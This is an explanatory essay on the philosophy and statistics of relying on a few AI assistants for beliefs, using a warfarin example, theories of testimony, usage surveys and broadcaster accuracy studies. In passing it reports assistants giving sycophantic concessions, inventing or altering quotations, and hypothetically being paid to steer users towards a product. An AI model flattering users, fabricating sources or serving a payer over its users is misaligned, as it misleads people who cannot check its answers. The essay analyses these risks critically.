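# Relying on a few AI assistants for what we believe: correlated error, capture and safeguards

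## What does it mean to depend on a few AI assistants for one's beliefs?

An AI assistant is a system that answers questions in its own words, either in conversation, as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude do, or at the top of a search page. In the countries that pollsters have followed longest, about half of adults now use a standalone assistant every week, most commonly to look things up.

Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, has a headache and asks an AI assistant whether she can take ibuprofen. The answer is no, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding, and paracetamol at an ordinary dose is usually safer. She takes paracetamol, though she has read no trials, doesn't know how warfarin works, and was given no link to a source. According to Search Engine Journal, only 6.8% of ChatGPT's answers in the United States linked to an outside source in May 2026. In Pew Research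 Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 US adults, 20% said they use chatbots to get medical advice.

Her new belief shows epistemic dependence, which means believing something because a source says so, without having the evidence oneself. Philosophers call what she relied on testimony, meaning any statement that a hearer learns from by taking the speaker's word. A pharmacist's remark is testimony, and so is the assistant's answer if a machine can count as a speaker. Philosophers have long disputed what a hearer needs besides the speaker's word. Her trust is warranted if the source's reliability, together with her reasons or protections, justifies it. One correct answer is not enough to justify it, because a coin toss could have produced the same "no".

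Suppose she checks the answer with another assistant. If the makers of both trained them on the same outdated page, both may repeat its mistake, and she learns very little from the second answer. Correlated errors are errors that different sources make on the same questions more often than they would by chance. Or suppose a drug company pays the assistant's owner to steer people towards its own painkiller. That would be capture, which means that a source serves an owner, payer, government or other interest at the expense of those who rely on it. In both cases, the answer on her screen would look the same as an honest and accurate one.

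### Hardwig's defence of relying on others

Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that it is usually bad advice to tell someone in the woman's position to look into the matter herself. He believes, for example, that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding, but he has no evidence for either. He could gather the evidence for any one of his beliefs of this kind, but not for all of them, because there is more of it than he could gather in a lifetime.

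In Hardwig's example, A is an expert with evidence for some proposition p, and B is a layperson with none. B can still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. B's reasons concern A, including whether A has done the necessary inquiry, and they add nothing to the case for p itself. So a chain of people taking each other's word has to end with someone who holds the evidence. Hardwig thinks B's belief in p is rational even if B could never carry out the inquiry or follow A's reasoning. Otherwise, we would have to accept that the more a culture knows, the less rational its members are.

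Hardwig calls Kant's ideal of thinking for oneself romantic. A person who followed it on every subject would end up with beliefs that are "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". A layperson can check up on an expert, but generally only by asking another expert to vouch for the first, which lengthens the chain of dependence without ending it. Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

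If that is right, dependence is not a fault in itself. But Hardwig allows exceptions, which may matter more than the rule for AI assistants. A layperson can rationally refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, is covering for colleagues, or is giving in to pressure from them. He adds that such charges seem to count for more when they come from a layperson than from a peer. A peer can test a biased colleague's argument on its merits, whereas a layperson can only decide whether to accept it. Most of these exceptions are forms of capture, so the people least able to check an assistant's answers have the most reason to ask who controls it.

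It is also unclear how much of the argument applies to a machine. Hardwig's expert has carried out sustained and systematic inquiry. An assistant answering a question about warfarin has run no trials, and its place in the chain is closer to C's than to A's because it restates what pharmacologists found. The woman's belief is well founded only if the chain reaches those pharmacologists and no error was introduced along the way. One could defend her with Hardwig's claim that a lesser expert's opinion is still better than a layperson's own. But that compares the assistant only with her own guess, and she also had the leaflet in the box and could probably have asked a pharmacist.

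### One user and a million users

One person can be justified in trusting a source even if it would be harmful for millions of people to trust the same source.

Suppose an assistant gets one drug question in a hundred wrong. For the woman, relying on it may be a good bet. Now suppose a million people ask the same question. If they are spread evenly over a thousand pharmacists, each with an independent 1% chance of getting it wrong, about ten pharmacists will err and about 10,000 people will get bad advice. The other 990 or so pharmacists will give good advice, so there is a fair chance that someone will notice the discrepancy. If all million people instead ask one assistant and receive the same answer, the expected number of misinformed people is still 10,000, but there is a 99% chance that nobody is misinformed and a 1% chance that everybody is. If everybody is, none of them has a neighbour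 who got a different answer.

The example somewhat exaggerates the contrast, since assistants vary their answers with the wording of the question and pharmacists share textbooks. A single source also has an advantage, because its owner can correct it for everyone at once, which nobody can do with a thousand pharmacists. Still, the example shows why the overall result may be unsafe even when each of a million people is justified in trusting the source. Concentrated dependence, in which many people's beliefs rest on the same few sources, is a property of the whole population, and no individual user can see it from their own experience.

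### Where dependence can concentrate

Sources are hard to count because dependence can concentrate at three levels: the assistant that people open, the trained AI model that produces its answers (the underlying model), and the current documents it looks up and uses in those answers (retrieval). Four neighbours might put the warfarin question to four different products. Two of the products run on the same underlying model, and all four retrieve the same health-service page. The neighbours then have four sources if we count assistants, three if we count models and one if we count documents.

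A company's bad decision about how its assistant behaves affects that assistant's users, but a flaw in an underlying model can affect the users of every product built on it. Microsoft launched its Copilot assistant on OpenAI's models, the same family that runs ChatGPT, and Google has used its Gemini models for both the Gemini app and the AI answers in its search engine. So someone who checks ChatGPT against Copilot, or Gemini against a Google search, may be consulting closely related models without knowing it.

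Website owners can count the visitors that assistants send them, which gives indirect evidence of the documents those assistants use. Search Engine Land reported that many sites lost half their traffic from ChatGPT in the autumn of 2025, and attributed the loss to the model beginning to favour Wikipedia and Reddit. In the traffic data it follows, visits from ChatGPT fell from 448,412 to 213,345 in one month, while referrals from other assistants held steady. Clicks are only a rough guide to the documents an assistant uses, and the explanation is the publication's own inference. If this explanation is correct, one company's product change narrowed the range of sources behind a very large number of answers, and most users would have had no way to tell.

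Concentration at one level can also offset dispersion at another, or the reverse. A single assistant that draws on many independent documents may provide a better spread of sources than five assistants that all rely on one encyclopedia.

### How many people, and which assistants

For *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2026) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of nine countries (the United States, Argentina, Japan, Australia and five in Europe) in August and September 2026. In the six countries with earlier data, weekly use of standalone AI assistants rose from 34% in 2025 to 51% in 2026, and daily use rose from 16% to 28%. The respondents came from online panels with quotas for characteristics such as age and education. Differences of a couple of percentage points mean little, but these increases are much larger.

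Simon (2026) reported in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 38% of people had used AI to get information in the past week, up from 11% in 2024. Some 57% had seen an AI answer in a search engine, many presumably without looking for one. Among people who used an assistant for factual questions, 75% trusted the answers, as did 76% of those who used one for advice. Yet when asked why they use AI, 64% chose faster and easier answers and only 21% chose more reliable information than they get elsewhere. This suggests that few people chose their assistant by comparing its accuracy with the alternatives, though it can be sensible to pick the quickest of several sources one considers good enough.

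US survey data show a similar trend. In August 2026, 59% of US adults told Pew that they see AI summaries in search results often or extremely often, up from 45% a year before (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). Eddy notes that the summaries may have become more common, or people may be noticing them more.

Each assistant's share of use depends heavily on what is counted. ChatGPT leads comfortably by number of people in the Pew Research Center survey from February. Its lead in website visits has shrunk. PPC Land, citing the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb, put ChatGPT at 52.7% of worldwide generative AI web traffic in May 2026, down from 76.4% a year earlier, and Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) puts Gemini at over a quarter. Fortune (2026) reported a similar decline in phone apps, using data from the firm Apptopia. But the marketing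 firm Graphite combined web and app sessions for six assistants and estimated ChatGPT's share at more than four-fifths, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

| Assistant | US adults who ever use it, Feb 2026 (Pew Research Center) | App market share, early 2026 (Fortune) | Web traffic, May 2026 (PPC Land, Similarweb) | Web and app sessions, Sept 2026 (EconoTimes) |
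|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 45.3% | 52.7% | over 81% |
| Gemini | 24% | 25.2% | over 25% | under 10% |
| Copilot | 17% | – | – | not counted |
| Meta AI | 14% | – | – | not counted |
| Grok | 8% | 15.2% | – | under 10% |
| Claude | 6% | – | – | under 10% |

Part of the gap comes from apps. Graphite's earlier study, *Five Percent*, found that 83% of ChatGPT use took place in mobile apps, which web counts miss. Apps can't be the whole explanation, because Apptopia also measures them and arrives at 45%. Counting sessions gives extra weight to heavy users, and Graphite leaves out Copilot and Meta AI. In all the traffic measures, one to three companies account for most of the use. But Simon and colleagues found that the average weekly user opens about two assistants, so complete reliance on one product is probably not typical.

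All these shares also exclude the AI answers in search engines. Search Engine Journal reports that search still draws 3.3 billion unique visitors a month, compared with 655 million for AI chatbots, so Google's influence on what people believe is probably much larger than Gemini's share in the table.

For news, at least, people still depend little on AI assistants. The Reuters Institute surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its latest Digital News Report (2026). One chapter, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026), found that 10% use chatbots for news weekly, up from 7%, and only 1% call them their main news source. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) found that 65% of US adults never get news from chatbots and 1% prefer them as a news source. But news is only a small part of what people ask about, and these figures don't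 cover other questions, such as one about warfarin. A third of those who use chatbots for news told the Reuters Institute that they ask a chatbot how reliable a news source is. In Hardwig's terms, they are relying on the assistant to vouch for the experts as well as to report the news.

Trust is also far from universal. In the same chapter, 44% of people who use chatbots trust the news they give, compared with 17% of people who don't use them. Perhaps trusting people are more likely to use chatbots, or perhaps using them builds trust; a survey at one point in time cannot separate the two. Trust also doesn't seem to depend on chatbots being free of errors. In Haner's data, 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots said they encounter inaccurate information there at least sometimes, which reflects only the errors they recognised.

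## When is a person justified in believing what an assistant says?

Whether the woman on warfarin was justified in believing the assistant depends on who has to supply the justification. Some philosophers say the hearer does, some say the speaker does, and some say both do.

### Reasons of the hearer's own

Reductionists hold that only what a hearer has perceived, remembered and inferred can justify her in taking a speaker's word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, this view requires her to have positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. She must also have no unanswered defeater. A defeater is information that removes a justification one would otherwise have, such as the news that a witness was drunk.

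The view goes back to David Hume. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes his remark that no species of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony. But Hume thought we believe witnesses because we have found from experience that their reports usually match the facts.

This standard is too strict for testimony in general. Nobody has personally checked enough reports about medicine or history to meet it, and someone who checks Alice's word against Bill's needs a reason to believe Bill. The standard also doesn't distinguish between subjects, though a speaker may be reliable on one and unreliable on another. A friend can be an authority on his own taste in music and a poor source on politics. Likewise, the woman can infer little from an assistant's success with recipes about how well it handles drug interactions.

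Elizabeth Fricker holds that a hearer should assess each speaker on each occasion. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, recounts Fricker's view that it is gullible to presume a speaker is trustworthy. A trustworthy speaker is sincere and competent on the subject. The hearer should look for the best explanation of what the speaker says. If a friend reports a flying saucer, she may be joking, she may have lost her mind, or she may have seen one. The hearer should believe her only if the best explanation of her report is that she is sincere and competent.

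The woman could try to assess the assistant's "no" in the same way. She may have reason to think it competent if she has been able to check many of its past answers, or if she supposes that a warning as common as this one appears in most of the text its makers trained it on. Sincerity has no obvious counterpart in a machine. The nearest is whether the owner has shaped the answer for its own ends, and she can't see that. So under Fricker's test, her belief is unjustified if she simply accepted the answer, and possibly justified if she had checked the assistant's answers to similar questions and found them reliable. If she checked them with a second assistant, her reasons rest on more testimony.

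Critics think this standard is too strict for people. A traveller in a strange city asks a passer-by for directions to her hotel and seems justified in following them, though she knows nothing about him. A reductionist can reply that she knows a good deal about the situation, for example that residents tend to know their own streets and rarely gain by misleading visitors. An assistant's user has less such background knowledge. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) surveys the strategies we use with more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new difficulty.

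### A default right to believe

Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what a speaker tells her unless she has a defeater, even without prior evidence that the speaker is reliable. Thomas Reid compared testimony with perception, which we also rely on without first proving that it works. He thought that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, and that they have some sense of when not to believe them. C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge defended modern versions of this view, and Coady objected that nobody could do the checking that Hume's view seems to require.

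On this view, the woman is justified because she had heard nothing against the assistant or its answer. *Epistemic Alignment* (2025) describes the use of uncited answers in the same way, as acceptance in the absence of known defeaters. People probably do behave this way, but the description doesn't establish whether they are entitled to.

The standard objection to the default is that it permits gullibility. In Jennifer Lackey's example, aliens drop a notebook, apparently written in English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. A reader has no defeater for the report but no reason to accept it either, so believing it seems irrational. Reid's account of human nature covers neither the notebook nor an assistant, but people have far more experience of assistants than of alien notebooks. That experience helps the woman's case, but it is the kind of evidence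 that reductionists require.

Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson offer a partial remedy by requiring the hearer to watch for defeaters as well as lack them. The woman might meet this requirement, because she would presumably have balked at advice to triple her dose of warfarin. But she would probably have missed a less obvious error.

Burge's version raises a further difficulty because he holds that testimony passes on the speaker's own justification, so the hearer's belief rests on whatever evidence supports the speaker's. If the assistant has no beliefs, it has no justification of its own to pass on, and the woman inherits the pharmacologists' evidence only if the system between them and her counts as transmitting their justification.

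### Assurance, and a burden shared by both sides

Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman think that both camps overlook what a speaker does in telling someone something. A friend who tells you that the ice cream shop is open invites you to trust her and guarantees that it is. In Hinchman's definition, a speaker tells a hearer that p if the hearer recognises that the speaker, in asserting p, intends the hearer to gain a reason to believe p, to recognise this intention, and to gain the reason by recognising it. An assurance counts in favour of p only because the speaker means it to, unlike a fingerprint, which is evidence whether or not anyone meant to leave it. Assurance theorists therefore deny that an assurance is evidence at all.

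By this standard, the assistant gave the woman no assurance, however accurate it was, unless it has intentions and can answer for its words. No one at the company intended her to believe that sentence, since no employee had seen it. The company could still offer a general guarantee, as a thermometer maker does, by accepting liability for answers about drugs, but a notice that answers may contain mistakes disclaims responsibility instead.

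Lackey objects that assurance makes no difference to justification. Suppose Evelyn overhears your friend telling you about the shop. Nobody assured her of anything, but if she knows as much about your friend as you do, her belief seems as justified as yours. Lackey seems right about the single remark, but a practice of giving assurances may raise reliability even if no single assurance does. For example, a pharmacist who has to answer for bad advice has a reason to take care with every customer, including those who only overhear.

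On Lackey's own view, the speaker must in fact be reliable, and the hearer needs only enough reason to make relying on the speaker not irrational. The woman's past experience with the assistant might give her enough reason. Whether the assistant is reliable depends on how often it gets questions like hers right, which she may never learn. So of two users with the same reasons, one can be justified and the other not, because one's assistant handles drug questions well and the other's handles them badly. Lackey's view fits the idea of warranted trust better than its rivals do, since it requires a reliable source as well as reasons in the user.

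It also allows for speakers who don't believe what they say. In another of Lackey's cases, Stella, a creationist teacher, teaches her pupils the textbook account of human evolution. She doesn't believe it, but they can come to know it from her. An assistant without beliefs might pass on knowledge in the same way, although Lackey wouldn't call this testimony, because she reserves that word for what we learn from persons.

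### Whether the answer is testimony at all

The mainstream view agrees with her that machines do not count as testifiers. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three assumptions behind this view: that machines lack intentions, that nobody can assess them as rational and responsible agents, and that they cannot be objects of trust.

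The last assumption depends on a distinction between trust and reliance. Annette Baier held that a person we trust can betray us, whereas a thing we rely on can only disappoint us. Karen Jones concluded that trust is not an attitude we can take towards machinery. Someone who trusts a bridge is really trusting the people who built and maintain it. The woman likewise relies on the assistant, and if she trusts anyone, it is the company that owns it. A wrong answer drawn from an outdated page would disappoint her, but if a drug company had paid for the answer, the assistant's owner would have betrayed her.

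A person who denies that an assistant's output is testimony may still be justified in believing it. Fricker calls recorded announcements at railway stations "fake testimony", but she doesn't think passengers lose their basis for believing one when they learn that an automated system produced it. The case for believing an assistant is a little weaker, because someone at the railway is presumably responsible for the timetable.

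Several writers have looked for a category in between. Freiman and Miller, in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, use the term quasi-testimony, on which devices can assert or testify under some conditions but still differ from people in relevant ways. Some of the differences they pointed to, such as trouble with puns and with questions out of context, shrink as the systems improve, but the absence of responsibility remains. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, prefers to speak of technology-based beliefs, because a fuel gauge gives only a sign, whereas an assistant produces sentences whose content one can examine. He also discusses Ernest Sosa's view that we may trust our senses by default but need a rational basis for relying on an instrument, which we build up through repeated use. If an assistant is an instrument, we have no default right to trust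 it, and the woman needs a track record whichever theory of human testimony is correct.

Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, give the most direct argument against machine testimony. They argue that asserting something is an action and only a moral agent can answer for an action, so nobody can hold a machine to account for the quality of its claims. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) argues that an AI system that cannot assert may still transmit knowledge, though in a different way from an ordinary assertion. This view is compatible with both reductionism about testimony and its denial.

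Reliabilists go further and base justification on accuracy. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) holds that a system needs neither understanding nor intentions to give justified outputs, provided that it reliably tracks the truth. The team works at Google, which has an obvious interest in the matter. Fricker has argued since 1987 that reliability is not enough to explain knowledge from testimony. In her view, giving testimony and learning from it draw on the same skill, which includes understanding what it is to tell someone something.

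*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) argues that language models do not track truth at all. A model picks each next word from a probability distribution, and on this account nothing in that procedure separates true continuations from false ones. Outputs match the facts when the statistical patterns of language happen to match them, or when something external, such as retrieval, constrains the outputs. As an objection to reliabilism, this is weaker than it looks, because a process is reliable if its results are mostly true, however it produces them. But the argument does bear on where an assistant's reliability comes from. If it comes from the texts people wrote and the corrections they made, it may not last if people stop providing them.

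*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model trained on human text inherits what people have told each other but lacks a speaker's standing to vouch for it. This inheritance supports the model's outputs only if correction aimed at the truth survives selection and training. The paper predicts that models will preserve the general features of a practice more consistently than sources or defeaters (reasons to give up a belief). If so, an assistant might retain a well-known warning about ibuprofen but lose the retraction of a lesser-known study.

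DuVall concludes that a language model can be a credible expert in limited circumstances, but not a credible ordinary testifier under reductionism, non-reductionism or the view that divides the burden. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* proposes modelling AI systems as human testifiers without claiming that they are. One can then apply theories of testimony to the warfarin answer and leave open whether a machine can be a speaker.

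### "I would have heard about it by now"

People believe much of what they do partly because they expect they would have heard if it were false. Goldberg calls this coverage-supported belief. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* gives the example of Victoria, who overhears in Manhattan that Canada has declared war on the United States. She dismisses the claim because she would have heard about it by now if it were true.

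Goldberg gives five conditions for knowledge of this kind, plus a clause to exclude lucky guesses. There must be a source that tends to report on such matters. It must reliably uncover and publish them, and it must have had enough time to do so. Victoria must not have come across such a report, and she must be in a position where she would have come across one if it existed. For her belief to be justified, she must also be sensitive to the social conditions that make all this likely, including the institutions that gather and spread news where she lives.

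The woman on warfarin reasons in the same way when she keeps taking paracetamol. She assumes she would have heard if doctors had changed their minds about it. In the past, she might have heard from a newspaper, a leaflet or a pharmacist. If she now gets all her health information from the assistant, any correction would have to come through the same system that gave her the advice. If the advice came from an outdated page, that page could also keep the correction from reaching her, and she would then hear nothing whether the advice was right or wrong.

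Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance the advice is out of date, and that if it is, an independent channel would bring her the correction nine times in ten. By Bayes' rule, if she hears nothing, the chance that the advice is out of date falls to (0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95), or about 0.5%. If the correction has to come through the assistant and would reach her only one time in ten, the 0.1 becomes 0.9 and the chance falls only to about 4.5%. She hears nothing in either case, but in the second case that is almost no evidence that the advice is current.

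In *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, Levy (2026) extends Goldberg's idea to trust in experts. Hrishikesh Joshi had argued that laypeople may trust experts only if they can see the experts respond to objections, even poor ones. Levy replies that people who cannot judge an objection cannot judge the response either. They can instead reason that a good objection would have received a proper response by now. For that, they must be justified in believing that experts would have addressed any objection worth addressing, that a good enough objection would have changed expert opinion, and that they themselves would have heard of the change. Their justification for believing they would have heard depends on the wider community as well as on experts, so an unreliable assistant could undermine it even if nothing was wrong in medicine itself.

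Levy accepts that coverage has limits. The media would not report a tiny revision to the estimated warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, so we can't infer from their silence that no such revision has occurred. But he thinks coverage still protects the broad beliefs that laypeople act on. The warfarin case casts doubt on that claim, because a revised warning about two drugs may never make the news even if it matters a great deal to people who take both. For such questions, an assistant that looks up current guidance might provide better coverage than a newspaper, provided that its retrieval works.

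It is hard to notice what a source leaves out when you rely on it. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* also describes Jim, a white worker in Detroit in the 1980s. A colleague mentions that police keep stopping Black drivers for no legitimate reason, and Jim rejects the claim because he would have read about it. The claim is true, but racial injustice has kept the news from reaching him. *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* (2025) reports a related point from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, that epistemic bubbles, which leave out relevant voices, perhaps by accident, lack reliable coverage. Jim still heard the truth from a colleague, but he might not have if everyone at the factory had put the question to the same assistant.

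### Is concentration itself a defeater?

One can build these points into an argument that concentrated dependence undermines trust even when nobody has found anything wrong with the source:

1. A hearer has a default right to believe a source only while someone polices its errors.
2. When one source dominates, that policing weakens.
3. A user who knows this has a reason to doubt that errors would come to light, and so loses the default.

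Reid would reject the opening premise, since he grounds the default in human nature. Other non-reductionists may be closer to accepting it. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes them as tying what we can learn from testimony to belonging to an epistemic community, and a community that never caught its members' errors would be a poor basis for a default right to believe them. The premise is also more plausible for assistants than for people. The dispositions Reid describes, to tell the truth and to spot an untrustworthy speaker, evolved, or were given to us, for dealing with one another. Without them, correction is the most likely way to keep the default from being mere gullibility. The premise is consistent with trusting pocket calculators, which nobody polices, because people tested them thoroughly before they stopped checking, and arithmetic doesn't go out of date.

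Whether dominance weakens policing depends partly on whether people keep checking. Marchal and colleagues fear that human review of AI agents' claims could become obsolete. The best reply is that a dominant source is also the most watched. Journalists, regulators, researchers and rivals all have reasons to look for its mistakes, and it has so many users that somebody should notice them. If each of n users has an independent chance q of spotting an error, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one in 100,000, at least one of a million users will almost certainly spot the error, but with a thousand users the chance is only about 1%.

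This is a good reply for common questions, but both numbers need care. The first should count only the people who ask the question, which may be a thousand for a rare pair of drugs even if the assistant has a billion users. The second, q, falls as dependence grows, because users usually spot a mistake by knowing something from elsewhere. If a million people ask but q has dropped to one in ten million, the chance of detection is under 10%. Professional watchers face the same difficulty if they check answers against documents that the assistant helped to write. Anyone who notices the mistake still has to reach the other users. So the premise seems doubtful for popular questions and fairly safe for obscure ones.

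The step most open to challenge is the claim that concentration removes the default justification for believing an assistant. Non-reductionists usually speak of defeaters that show testimony to be false or unlikely to be true, and concentration shows neither. If an assistant answers 99 drug questions in 100 correctly, gaining users doesn't change that figure. But some defeaters only stop the evidence from supporting the conclusion. Someone who learns that a red light is shining on a wall has no evidence that the wall is white, but she can no longer conclude from its look that it is red. Concentration could likewise remove a user's grounds for thinking that the assistant is still that accurate. Her trust would lose little support if she has recent test results on questions like hers, but nearly all of it if she was relying on the thought that someone would have complained about errors.

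She ends up worse off than a neighbour who has never thought about the matter. This may seem odd, but defeaters often have this effect. The neighbour's belief may be unjustified too. For Levy, coverage depends on how reliable the experts and channels actually are, so if corrections no longer get through, the neighbour's belief lacks that support whether he knows it or not.

The argument doesn't extend to a country with a single weather service, because the next day's weather shows everyone whether the forecast was wrong, even without a second source. Drug advice rarely gets such a test, because most headaches pass whatever one takes and a bleed can have many causes. Concentration is therefore a defeater only for questions that few people ask and whose answers experience doesn't correct. On those questions, a user who understands her situation needs positive reasons to believe the answer,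 as reductionists think she always does. An assistant could still deserve her trust if, for example, someone independent of its owner kept testing it on questions like hers and published the results where she would see them without asking the assistant.

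## How can someone who cannot check an answer judge its source?

Suppose the woman on warfarin asks a second assistant her question, and it answers that an occasional ibuprofen is fine. She now has two contradictory answers and can't judge the pharmacology behind either. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) posed the problem of how a novice with no usable opinion of her own can decide which of two rival human experts to believe. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* describes the philosopher Rico Hauswald's version, in which both rivals are AI systems.

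Hardwig had called a layperson's trust in an expert blind. Goldman thinks it doesn't have to be, because a layperson can have evidence about the experts even if she can't assess their claims. He lists five kinds: the arguments each expert offers, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who assess experts, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

### Arguments and fluency

An argument can directly justify a novice in believing its conclusion if she can see that its premises are true and support it. This is rare, because most of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell whether they are true. But if she watches two experts debate, and one rebuts every point while the other never does, the first is probably better informed. Goldman adds that quick, smooth replies may also suggest mastery, but only weakly, because skilled debaters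 and coached witnesses give them too.

Fluency is an even weaker sign in an assistant. It is evidence that an answer is right only to the extent that right answers are fluent more often than wrong ones. Suppose 98% of an assistant's right answers are fluent, and so are 96% of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, fluency then raises the odds that an answer is right by only about 2%. Persuasiveness may even be a bad sign. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) cites experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in which methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate.

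The woman could stage a debate by pasting each assistant's answer into the other and asking for a rebuttal. If one assistant pointed out that the other had ignored the warfarin, she would learn something. But if an assistant conceded, she couldn't tell whether the objection was good or the concession was sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to tell users what they want to hear.

She will probably learn more from the parts of an answer that she can check. She may not be able to judge a claim about bleeding risk, but she can open the linked page and see how old it is and whether it contains the claim. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC, found significant sourcing problems in 31% of responses, such as claims that the cited page didn't support. One answer about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors contained three invented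 or altered quotations. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "legitimacy laundering" for cases where retrieved documents lend authority to a conclusion they don't justify.

### Agreement, credentials and interests

Agreement from additional experts adds weight to a claim only if they reached their views at least partly independently, and it is doubtful how independently AI models reach theirs.

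People judge a pharmacist partly by her degree and licence. An AI assistant has exam scores and benchmark results instead, which are probably less informative. Someone who passes a pharmacy exam can usually also tell when a question is beyond her, so examiners don't need to test for that. A model with the same score may lack that ability. An assistant's scores also go out of date faster, because companies often replace the underlying model and may keep the product's name. The ChatGPT answers in the EBU study came from GPT-4o, and OpenAI has since released several successors to it.

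A novice can often find out about a source's interests more easily than its expertise. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A reader who knows nothing about oncology can still ask who paid for a report. Likewise, the woman can find out whether her assistant's owner sells advertising, but not whether an advertiser influenced this answer.

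Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, suggests that AI authorities may have fewer conflicts of interest than human ones because they operate without social or economic pressures. That may be true of a scan-reading system that a hospital has bought and validated, but the owner of a consumer assistant is under considerable economic pressure. Goldman also warns that a bias may affect a whole field, and then its other experts can't help a novice detect it. If the owners of all the leading assistants shared a commercial interest, comparing their products might not reveal its influence.

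### What sixty correct answers prove

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. He argues that a novice who can't judge an answer when it is given can sometimes check it later, because a question can be esoteric at one time and easy at another. In 2000, few people could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see for themselves. Similarly, someone who has no idea how to repair an air conditioner can tell whether it works afterwards. People ask assistants many questions of this kind, about software faults, recipes and train times.

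Suppose the woman has checked 60 of her assistant's answers and found no errors. If the assistant's error rate is p and its errors are independent, the chance of 60 correct answers is (1 − p)⁶⁰. When p is 5%, that chance is about 4.6%, so she can put the error rate below about 5% with 95% confidence. The rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of checks, gives the same result.

Even at a 5% error rate, someone who asks ten questions a day gets a wrong answer every two days on average. The woman would need about 300 correct answers in a row to bring the bound down to 1%. If she had found one error among the 60, the bound would be nearly 8%.

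The bound also holds only for questions like the ones she checked, and people mostly check what is easy to check. Suppose she can check only the easy questions, and the assistant gets 1% of those wrong. She then has a 55% chance of finding no errors in 60 checks (0.99⁶⁰), even if the assistant gets 15% of the hard questions wrong.

Such a gap is likely because an answer stated on many web pages is usually easy to check, and an assistant can find or learn it from those pages too. When the British consumer organisation Which? tested assistants on money questions, the assistants did better on simple queries whose answers were easy to find online. In the EBU study, 9% of responses about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had significant problems other than sourcing, compared with 48% of responses about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war.

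She must also notice the errors. If she catches only half of them, 60 apparently correct answers put the error rate below about 10%, not 5%. In YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding*, one in nine of those who use AI for facts every day said they had never encountered a hallucination (a false or invented statement). Among people who use AI to gather facts, 35% of those who rarely or never encountered hallucinations rated AI's trustworthiness at six or more out of ten, compared with 21% of those who encountered them often. Some of the trusting users may be getting better answers, but others may be missing the errors.

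Kasneci and Kasneci use "calibration debt" to mean the gap between how much people rely on a system and how much independent evidence warrants. They suggest that the gap widens as people get satisfactory results, because severe failures are too rare to correct it. This is a hypothesis rather than a measurement, but it fits the fact that a user can build up a long, genuine record of success without ever testing the answers that matter most.

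### How accurate assistants are

Professional testers can check answers that the woman can't, so their results could provide the track record she lacks. In a large EBU study in May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 responses and found at least one significant problem in 45%. The 45% includes faults other than inaccuracy. Sourcing problems were the most common, and 20% of responses had significant problems with accuracy. Several assistants named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and one of them gave the date he died in the same answer.

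The broadcasters had an interest in the result because assistants compete with them for audiences. They also asked the assistants to use their own journalism where possible. Ordinary users rarely do this, and it may have produced extra sourcing errors. Both are reasons to give the accuracy figure more weight than the 45%.

The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. In the BBC's own results, the share of responses with significant problems fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but that drop could be due to chance, since the first round had 362 responses and the second had 237. The first round used paid versions of some products, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

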